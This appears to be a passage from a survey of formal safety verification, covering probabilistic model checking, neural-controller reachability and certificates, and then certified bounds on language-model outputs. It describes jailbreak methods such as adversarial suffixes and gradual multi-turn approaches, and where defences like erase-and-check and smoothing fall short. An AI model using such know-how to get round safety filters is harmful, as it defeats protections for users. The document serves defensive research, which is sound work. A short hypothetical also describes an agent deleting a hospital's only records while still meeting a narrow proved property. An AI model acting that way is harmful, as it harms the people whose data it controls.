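Fairness is a common restriction in software that runs several processes at once. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems (Technical Report)* (2017) uses process fairness, which requires the scheduler to pick every process infinitely often. *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness* (Baier and Kwiatkowska, 1998) gave an early algorithm for checking probabilistic systems under fairness assumptions.

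Fairness helps to prove that something good eventually happens. Suppose an alarm program shares a computer with another program. The lowest probability that the alarm ever sounds is 0 over all schedulers, because a scheduler could run the other program for ever, but it is 1 over fair schedulers.

Assuming fairness does not help prove that failure is unlikely if a scheduler can still become fair after any finite sequence of steps. A failure happens after finitely many steps, so a scheduler can cause it first and behave fairly afterwards. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) relies on a lemma that the maximum probability of reaching a given state is the same with and without fairness, and that some fair scheduler attains it. In the two-step example, requiring the environment to choose A infinitely often would leave the bound for the first two steps at 0.36. Requiring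 it to use B at most once lowers the bound because that rule excludes some finite runs.

### Reachable sets for neural controllers

Cars, aircraft and robots move through a continuum of states, so a model checker cannot list every state. Engineers describe the physical part, called the plant, with equations of motion, and the network reads the plant's state at regular intervals and sets the controls. Network verifiers such as those in VNN-COMP usually check a single pass through a network, while closed-loop tools have to track the network and the plant together.

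Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible initial states, computes every control signal the network could give, and then computes every state the plant could reach before the next reading. Those states become the starting set for the next step. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) describes how this procedure reduces a long time horizon to repeated one-step problems. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over that horizon from every initial state considered.

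The computed sets are again larger than the true ones, and the excess now accumulates over time as well as over layers. For example, if a plant's next position is x + u and its controller sets u = −x/2, the position halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a tool that treats the two as independent computes that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the computed range runs from −58 to 58, while the true position is within 0.001 of zero. Good tools therefore record how u depends on x, but they still lose some precision at every step.

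### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The best public comparison of these tools is ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. The competition does not rank them. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025).

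| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | Depends on the pilot and the speed |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved by three tools |
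| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Proved for one controller, violated for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

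These networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas VNN-COMP tools proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. The starting sets are often small too. The unicycle begins in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading and speed each known to within 0.01.

CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the claim only after making each of the six starting ranges a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. For the balanced pole, CORA reduced each of the four ranges to 40% of its width, covering under 3% of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that acting so often makes the bounds too loose. They attribute the failure on the docking task to its safety rule, a speed limit that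 depends non-linearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but its reachable sets grew out of control.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 2 seconds to verify the navigation controller trained on whole sets of states and 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one, trained on single points. Otherwise there was little progress from 2025. The benchmarks were the same, and almost the same problems were proved, violated or left unsolved, although JuliaReach became faster.

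### Proofs for unlimited time

All these proofs cover at most 40 seconds of simulated time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains that the errors in reachable sets compound at every step, so this method cannot cover unlimited time.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network controller, whether the system ever reaches an unsafe state. Their proof needs only a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and a plant that feeds each output back as the next input. The three numbers hold the current line of a simple program and its two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. Two counters are enough for any computation, so deciding whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state would solve the halting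 problem. Unlike a single pass through a network, the loop can run for ever. The proof needs counters that can grow without limit, which no real computer provides.

As with Rice's theorem, a proof for a particular system may still exist. The usual form is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
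3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 in every state that can follow x.

The first condition ensures that the system starts on the safe side, and the third ensures that it stays there at every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states this theorem with a slightly different third condition.

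Suppose the environment in the halving example also pushes the system at each step, so that the next position is x/2 + d, with d between −0.4 and 0.4. The system starts within 0.5 of zero, and positions 1 or more from zero are unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 0.8 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.3 at the start and at least 0.2 in the unsafe region. If |x| is at most 0.8, the next position is at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from zero. The third condition holds for every push in the range at every step, so the proof covers every strategy for choosing these pushes, including strategies that adapt to observations of the system.

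A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. If the target is x = 0, the function is a continuous V with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 elsewhere, and V falls at every step from any state other than 0. Without pushes, V(x) = x² works in the example, because each step divides it by four. If V falls only within some region, a system that starts there might still leave before it settles. Engineers therefore look for a limit c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region. From any of those states, the system stays among them and approaches the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. A solver called dReal proved that the Lyapunov conditions hold for this controller throughout a stated region.

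Such functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B or V. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The network first learns to meet the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then checks them over the whole state space. Researchers can add any counterexample to the training data and repeat the process. Each condition concerns at most one step, so the check resembles the set-based problems of earlier sections. α,β-CROWN can perform it for some Lyapunov functions.

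Checking certificates is still the bottleneck. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods rely on logic solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. Lyapunov functions cause a further difficulty near the target, where V hardly changes from one moment to the next. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that, in this region, some earlier certificates fail to establish that the system settles.

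*Vancomycert* describes another approach, VerSAILLE, which does not need a separate certificate for each network. Engineers first use a theorem prover to show that a set of control actions keeps the plant safe for ever. They then use an ordinary network verifier to prove that the network always outputs an action from that set. The hard proof about behaviour over time covers only the plant and the permitted actions, so engineers can replace the network without repeating that proof. Researchers have demonstrated VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance.

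### When the strategy changes

Some of the ARCH-COMP proofs cover a narrower range of behaviour than their names suggest. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front receives a constant command to slow down at 2 metres per second squared. Real cars can brake several times as hard in an emergency, and none of the four proofs covers braking that hard. On the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach treated a small disturbance as a constant of unknown size, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

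The aircraft benchmark shows how the result depends on the strategy. An aircraft descends towards another one about 130 feet below it. Each second, a network advises the pilot, who can usually choose among three accelerations that follow the advice. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. The full requirement covers every choice the pilot could make, but tools that cannot handle this may instead assume that the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

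| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the proof for the middle acceleration is correct, but a pilot who follows the same advice with a different acceleration comes too close. One bad run refutes a claim about all pilots, so the results in the table settle three of the four cases for the full requirement. The case of 19.5 feet per second remains open. The second rule, which Sasaki and colleagues call the worst case, picks the worst acceleration only for the current step, and a choice that looks better now could lead to worse advice later. With three choices in each of ten seconds, there are at most 59,049 sequences, so checking them all seems feasible, but no such check was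 reported for any of the tools.

Even the order of events can matter. In the example with pushes, suppose each push has size 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the pushes alternate between left and right, a system that starts within 0.5 of zero always stays within 0.85 of zero. If they all go to the right, a system that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.85 and then to 1.025, which is unsafe.

If two strategies choose differently with probability at most ε at each step, their failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most Tε, because the two runs can be matched so that they diverge with at most that probability. A change of 0.001 per step adds at most 0.02 to the failure probability over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

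In the board game, the effects of small changes in probability build up quickly. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best strategy then wins with a probability between 0.43 and 0.80, depending on whether the changes hurt or help the player. When time is unlimited, a small change can reverse the outcome completely. *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* (2014) gives an example in which a slight change in the probabilities takes a fair scheduler from certain success to failure.

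An opponent is harder to defend against than random change, because an opponent who knows the defence can look for a strategy that the defence handles badly. For example, if a guard can watch only one of two doors, watching the left door provably stops an intruder who always uses it. An intruder who knows this uses the right door and always succeeds. If the guard instead picks a door at random each night, any intruder who cannot predict the choice succeeds half the time. This guarantee is much weaker than the first, but it holds against every strategy, even if the intruder knows how the guard chooses.

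The relevant number against an opponent is therefore the maximum over all strategies available to it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe tools that compute such values for stochastic games, in which both sides make choices. The set of strategies must still be chosen carefully. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games* (2021) studies games that are certain to end only if one player acts fairly. It is reasonable to assume that an operating system's scheduler is fair, but a hostile opponent has no reason to act fairly.

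### When one strategy is enough

A claim about one strategy, or a narrow class of strategies, is most useful when the system's design prevents all others. In the two-step example, a counter that blocks a second B makes 0.208 the bound for every environment, because the excluded strategies can no longer occur. The counter must work for every sequence of requests, but it is far easier to verify than a neural network. A controller's policy is also fixed by design as long as nobody retrains it, so the analysis of the bridge-maintenance policy does not need to consider other policies. The analysis does depend on the assumed rates at which bridges deteriorate.

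A guarantee for a single strategy can also cover a whole class if that strategy is provably the worst in the class. When a model checker computes a maximum, it can return a strategy that attains it, which engineers can study to see how failures arise. Sometimes the worst case follows from the system's structure, without a search. In the example with pushes, the next position x/2 + d rises with both x and d, so pushing right as hard as possible at every step gives the position furthest to the right. Two runs, one pushing right from the rightmost starting point and one pushing left from the leftmost, therefore bound all the others. The aircraft benchmark lacks such an argument because a small change in position can switch the network's advice.

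In the third case, engineers can inspect the partner's program. If two delivery robots meet in a corridor and the engineers have the code of both, the engineers can analyse the pair as one closed loop. They do not have to assume that the other robot might do anything, which would often make a proof impossible. The other robot's sensor readings and instructions still come from outside, so the proof has to cover every value these could take. The engineers also need evidence that the robot in the corridor runs the code they inspected, and an update to either program requires a new proof.

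## What has been proved about language models

The controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks steer systems described by at most 12 numbers. A language model's input and output are texts of any length, so most of the methods covered so far can't be applied to it.

A language model's inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, so they have no natural neighbourhoods. A verifier can put a box around the numerical codes of the tokens, but almost no point in that box corresponds to a text. The box also leaves out paraphrases and longer versions of the prompt.

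The output is usually random. Each run of the model, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability that a prompt p leads to the response t₁…tₙ is therefore a product:

μ(t₁…tₙ) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

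With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁶ responses of 32 tokens. Nearly all have positive probability, so the probability of a bad response is more useful to know than whether one exists.

The property is the hardest part to make precise. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. Verifiers therefore rely on an oracle, a program that reads a response and accepts or rejects it. The proof is about the oracle's verdict, which can differ from what people mean by "harmful" or "secure". The table gives four oracles from recent work.

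| Intended property | What the oracle rejects | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No leaked private data | Any of 3,294 email addresses from the published archive of the energy company Enron | A lucky guess based on similar addresses counts as a leak |
| No insecure code | Code that matches one of 26 text patterns or 38 syntax patterns | Insecure code that fits no pattern passes |
| No toxic language | Text that a classifier called Detoxify scores at 0.5 or higher | The classifier can misjudge a quotation |
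| No help with explosives | Any of three chemical names | A refusal that mentions a chemical counts as harmful |

Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine all testing. That is true, but it shows only that proofs are no worse than benchmarks in this respect. A proof removes the error from testing too few responses, but not the oracle's own error. The exact cut-off for toxicity, at least, mattered little in an earlier experiment, where lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the number of prompts certified as risky for one model from 246 to 251 out of 318.

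### All responses to one prompt

BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt satisfies the oracle. This is a very narrow claim about a specified strategy, because the strategy is to submit a single prompt once.

The program grows a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty one. At each step it picks the most probable branch that it has not yet settled. If the branch is incomplete, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which become new branches. If the response is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. Let S be the total probability of the accepted responses and F that of the rejected ones. Everything else could still go either way, so

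S ≤ P ≤ 1 − F.

These bounds hold whenever the program stops. It normally stops when no unsettled branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files. The oracle rejects any response containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of a password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12 and three other continuations 0.13 in total. With ε = 0.08, the search then settles four responses.

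| Response | Probability | Verdict | Forward passes so far | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Accepted | 3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.18 | Accepted | 3 | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Accepted | 7 | 0.58 to 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Rejected | 8 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The remaining probability of 0.33 is spread over branches below the tolerance. The program could have saved three passes by rejecting "rm" as soon as it appeared, since nothing that follows can remove it from the response. Rejecting "chmod" early as well would have lowered the upper bound to 0.83.

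A partial response is always at least as probable as any of its continuations. Wadhwa and colleagues use this to prove that any verifier that expands one branch per forward pass must expand every partial response whose probability is above ε. BEAVER expands only those. A faster method would have to settle many branches at once, for instance by analysing the weights.

They tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of violating the property was provably above 10%, safe if it was provably at most 10%, and open if neither was proved. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

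| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

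A model's size made little difference to whether BEAVER worked, because it uses only the next-token probabilities. The length and variety of the responses mattered more. Verifying privacy responses, which had at most 16 tokens, took 19 forward passes per prompt on average, while verifying code responses, which had at most 32 tokens, took 1,139. With 32 prompts in progress at once, verifying a code prompt took about two minutes, and a set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

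"Safe" is a weak label here because it allows one violation in ten responses, and stricter limits would take a lot of computation to verify. On the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the limit for Qwen3-4B in two steps.

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

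Each step used more than five times as much compute as the one before but closed less than 40% of the remaining gap. If this trend continued, reaching an average gap of 0.01 would take on the order of 100 million forward passes per prompt.

Ordinary sampling often takes less computation when a small chance of error is acceptable. Sampling 29 responses of 32 tokens takes 928 forward passes, and if none contains a violation, the violation probability is below 10% with 95% confidence. BEAVER used more forward passes than that on the average code prompt and left almost half of the prompts undecided. It reportedly certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as its baseline did. The baseline samples responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also avoids statistical error, so this result does not compare BEAVER with ordinary sampling.

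Long responses are harder still, because each one is so improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, and one of 1,000 tokens about 10⁻⁴⁶. No practical tolerance would let the program check such responses one by one. It can still prove that a prompt is risky if violations appear early, but to prove that a prompt is safe, it has to follow acceptable responses to the end.

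The effect already appears with 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues also studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER to the answer that follows. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 samples of reasoning on toxic prompts ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified only one of the resulting answers as safe, because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each too improbable to settle the question on its own.

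On the code task, BEAVER certified the answer as risky for 49% of that model's reasoning samples whose draft code had passed the oracle. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer added it, so the result does not show that the model replaced secure code with insecure code.

BEAVER's bounds hold for the model's unaltered probabilities and don't cover other sampling settings. Rounding can also change the probabilities a little from run to run, so the results are less exact in practice than in the proof. Outsiders cannot use BEAVER on a model they can reach only through an online service, though its developer can.

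### Lower bounds on rare harms

BEAVER follows the most probable responses, so it is badly suited to harms that a model produces only once in a million responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but steer the search towards harmful responses. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the program can count a whole branch as harmful as soon as the oracle rejects its beginning.

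The method collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. It averages the tested model's internal values over each group and takes the difference between the averages as a "harmful direction". It scores each partial response, or branch, by combining its similarity to this direction with its probability. It uses half of its budget to expand the branches with the highest scores and the other half to extend promising branches with their most probable next tokens. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds.

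The sum is a valid lower bound even if the harmful direction is useless, because a poor direction only makes the program miss harmful branches. But an implementation must count each branch no more than once, and the printed pseudocode omits the step that ensures this.

This method gives no useful upper bound, so Nazeri and colleagues take one from ordinary sampling. The table gives their results at the model's standard randomness. The sampler chose from only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens.

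| Model | Request | Certain lower bound | Upper bound from sampling, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.12 |

The upper bounds are high because a thousand tokens amount to at most a few dozen responses. A larger sample would lower them, but we would still learn very little from the lower bound for Phi-4. A model that gave a harmful answer with a probability equal to that bound would do so about once in 90 years at a billion queries a day. The true probability may be far higher, and the bound shows that harmful answers remain possible after the sampler discards unlikely tokens. The list of harmful responses may be more useful than the bound, since developers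 can train the model to avoid them.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the other method on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 19 code prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, while the other method certified 12. On toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the counts were 47 and 20. The comparison favours BEAVER because it tests for violations with a probability above 10%, while the other method was designed for much rarer ones.

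### Changes to a harmful prompt

In 2023, researchers showed that a program could find meaningless strings that make a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Adding a 20-token string to the end of the prompt could reduce GPT-3.5's refusal rate on harmful requests to 16%. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first defence against such strings to come with a proof.

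Erase-and-check uses a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to d tokens, and it rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P. One of the versions checked is then exactly P, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check must reject P + α, whatever α contains.

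With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. The query lower bound from the discussion of exhaustive claims does not apply, because the defender knows how the system treats each prompt. The result is a reasonable-domain claim about the system with its filter and does not establish anything about the language model itself.

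The same idea works if the attacker inserts tokens elsewhere, but the number of versions the filter must check rises quickly. The following numbers are for a prompt that arrives with 50 tokens.

| Permitted attack | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | About 800 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | About 18 million |

Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small and fast classifier. Checking a prompt took about 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six separate tokens. Faster variants that check only some versions of the prompt detected more than 90% of the attacks in tests but have no guarantee.

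The certificate guarantees that, under any permitted attack, the system detects at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter detects without an attack. That share was 92% of 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 prompts with DistilBERT trained for the task. The proof does not cover an attacker who picks a harmful prompt that the filter misses or who rewords the request.

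The theorem does not cover how the system treats harmless prompts, which matters because a filter that flags everything would score 100%. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless fragment in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 800 checks about 55%. Real errors on overlapping fragments are not independent. Kumar and colleagues found that the filter labelled 97% to 98% of harmless prompts correctly when checking for strings added at the end, but Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when it had to check for insertions.

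Most later defences adapt randomised smoothing by altering copies of the prompt instead of adding noise to copies of an image. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy and aggregates the responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because the success rate of attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε when at least k characters change, and fits the bound to data from two known attacks. This makes the guarantee more believable but narrower, since a new attack may tolerate more changes.

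Random deletion can avoid assumptions about how the attack works. Suppose the program keeps 10 randomly chosen tokens of a 100-token prompt and deletes the rest, and an attacker has replaced five tokens. A copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

C(95, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.58,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can therefore affect at most 42% of the copies. If the model refuses 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it still refuses at least 53% after the attack, so a majority vote gives the same result.

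The drawback is that the model must recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) protect the fixed parts of the prompt from deletion and train the model to handle the missing words. On Llama-3, their defence reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The certificate covers every attack that changes at most a stated number of tokens, but not a complete rewording.

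*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and proposes one that works with closed models because it needs only their responses.

### Distributions of prompts and conversations

Statistical certificates cover more varied prompts. A program generates prompts at random, and the model's responses give a standard confidence interval for its failure rate. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues introduced such certificates for bias and knowledge in 2024. The bias tests compare the model's responses to prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention. The knowledge questions each require the model to follow a chain of facts drawn at random from a database.

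*Lumos* (2025) offers a general way to specify such distributions. In one experiment, it combined each of ten requests with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training). For Qwen3-4B, the certified probability of a safe response was at most 0.21 on three requests and at least 0.54 on the other seven, a difference that an average over all ten would have hidden.

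For Llama-3.2-3B and the first request, the lower bound on the probability of a safe response was 0.60 with jailbreaks and 0.21 without them. The upper bound was 1 in both cases, so the interval is wider without jailbreaks, and the results do not show that jailbreaks made the model safer.

BEAVER can bound all possible responses to each prompt, instead of relying on one sampled response. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger set, so the number of risky prompts gives a statistical bound on the risky share of that set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the code prompts are risky for every model tested. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

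The full sets contain only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. At the reported speeds, verifying every prompt in a set would take about six hours or less per model and make the statistical step unnecessary. The more serious limitation is that the prompts came from published jailbreaks with random variations, and attackers can write others.

In a conversation, an attacker can also approach a harmful request gradually. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2026), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues treat a conversation as a random path through a network that links questions with related meanings. They sample these paths to bound the probability that the model gives a catastrophic response along the way. For the worst model, the lower bound reached 70%. This is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, but a low figure for another model would hold only for random paths.

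*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to bound the worst case over a whole conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The paper groups similar conversation states into "modes", bounds the risk within each mode and at each change of mode, and looks for the worst permitted path. If at most five turns can fall in the riskiest mode and every other turn is safe with probability 0.999, the bound rises to about 0.91. This improvement depends on showing that an attacker cannot keep the conversation in the riskiest mode for more than five turns.

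### Structured sets and weighted automata

A set of prompts can be too large to list but still have a simple description, such as every sentence that fits a template. Computer scientists describe such sets with finite automata, machines that read a text token by token and move between a fixed number of states. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting the language model into an automaton too, so that existing algorithms can analyse the model and the set together.

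A weighted automaton with r states gives each token w an r-by-r matrix M(w). It computes a number for a text w₁…wₙ by multiplication:

f(w₁…wₙ) = a M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) b,

where a and b are fixed lists of r numbers. The number can be the probability of the text. Since f has this simple form, a program can add up the values of all texts in a structured set without going through them individually.

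The construction first rewrites a transformer with one attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and updates a running summary. Since attention is a weighted average, the summary only needs the average so far and the total weight. The construction then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a combination of the same r rows, then an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. If the rank is higher, the program keeps the r strongest patterns in the table, and Agarwal and colleagues bound the resulting error.

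The first step needs repairs. The printed update rule already produces the weighted average, but the output formula divides by the total weight again. For two tokens with values 1 and 3 and a weight of 1 each, attention gives 2 and the printed formula gives 1. Removing the second division fixes this. The network must also have the last token before it processes the first, because the last token determines all the weights. A network that processes tokens from left to right would need a separate summary for each possible last token.

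The amount of computation required is a more fundamental problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Filling it would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ runs of the network and would cover only texts of at most four tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with length, and they have not implemented the method or tried it on a real transformer.

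They also describe a test for models whose weights are secret. It samples texts from the model and checks whether their distribution is close to that of a known automaton. If the absolute differences between the two distributions, summed over all texts, are at most ε, then the probability of any set of harmful texts differs by at most ε/2. A proof about the automaton would then apply to the model with that error. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, ε would have to be below two in a million. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the texts.

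According to the theorem, the test separates distances below ε from distances above ε. But the theorem relies on an existing test that can only separate distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, so distances between ε/3 and ε may get either answer.

### The models these guarantees reach

Nobody has proved a substantial exhaustive claim about the behaviour of a general-purpose language model by itself. The compact proofs discussed earlier cover every input, but only for tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. An output checker can make an exhaustive claim true for a system of any size if a program can check the property.

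Guarantees for reasonable inputs cover very large sets of altered prompts, but they apply to a model combined with a filter or smoothing procedure, not to the model alone. Guarantees under a specified strategy are available for the largest models. BEAVER has bounded a 70-billion-parameter model's responses to individual prompts, and statistical certificates work for models of any size because they need only the model's outputs.

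The most capable models of late 2026 are mostly closed, so outsiders can obtain statistical certificates for them but not BEAVER's bounds. Their developers also rarely publish the models' sizes. These models write thousands of tokens, use software tools and work on tasks for hours, while the proofs for the 70-billion-parameter model stop after 32 tokens. A developer could run BEAVER on such a model before releasing it, but with the same 32-token limit, the result would cover only about the first two dozen words of each answer.

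## From a theorem about the system to a claim about the world

Most of the properties discussed so far concern a system's output or a few physical quantities, such as an aircraft's position, but people usually care about wider effects. For example, a verifier might prove that an AI agent deletes no file outside one folder. If that folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records, the agent can satisfy the property and still do great harm by deleting them. A proof of safety therefore also needs a description of what the outputs cause and a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.

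Let M(w, a) be the set of outcomes that can follow when the system gives the output a in situation w, according to some mathematical description of its surroundings. Let S be the set of acceptable outcomes, and let x be the input that the system receives in situation w. The theorem then reads: for every situation w in the domain,

M(w, f(x)) ⊆ S.

Concluding from this that real outcomes will be acceptable requires three premises. The real outcome must always belong to M(w, f(x)), S must contain only outcomes that people would accept, and the running system must behave like the f in the proof. Rounding errors can make the third premise false, as the example with 32-bit arithmetic showed. No verifier can prove the first two, because they relate mathematical objects to something outside mathematics.

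### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues built their 2024 framework around these requirements. The world model describes the system's surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They call a system with this guarantee "guaranteed safe AI". The AI at its core can remain opaque because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

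The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overestimate the range of possible effects. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

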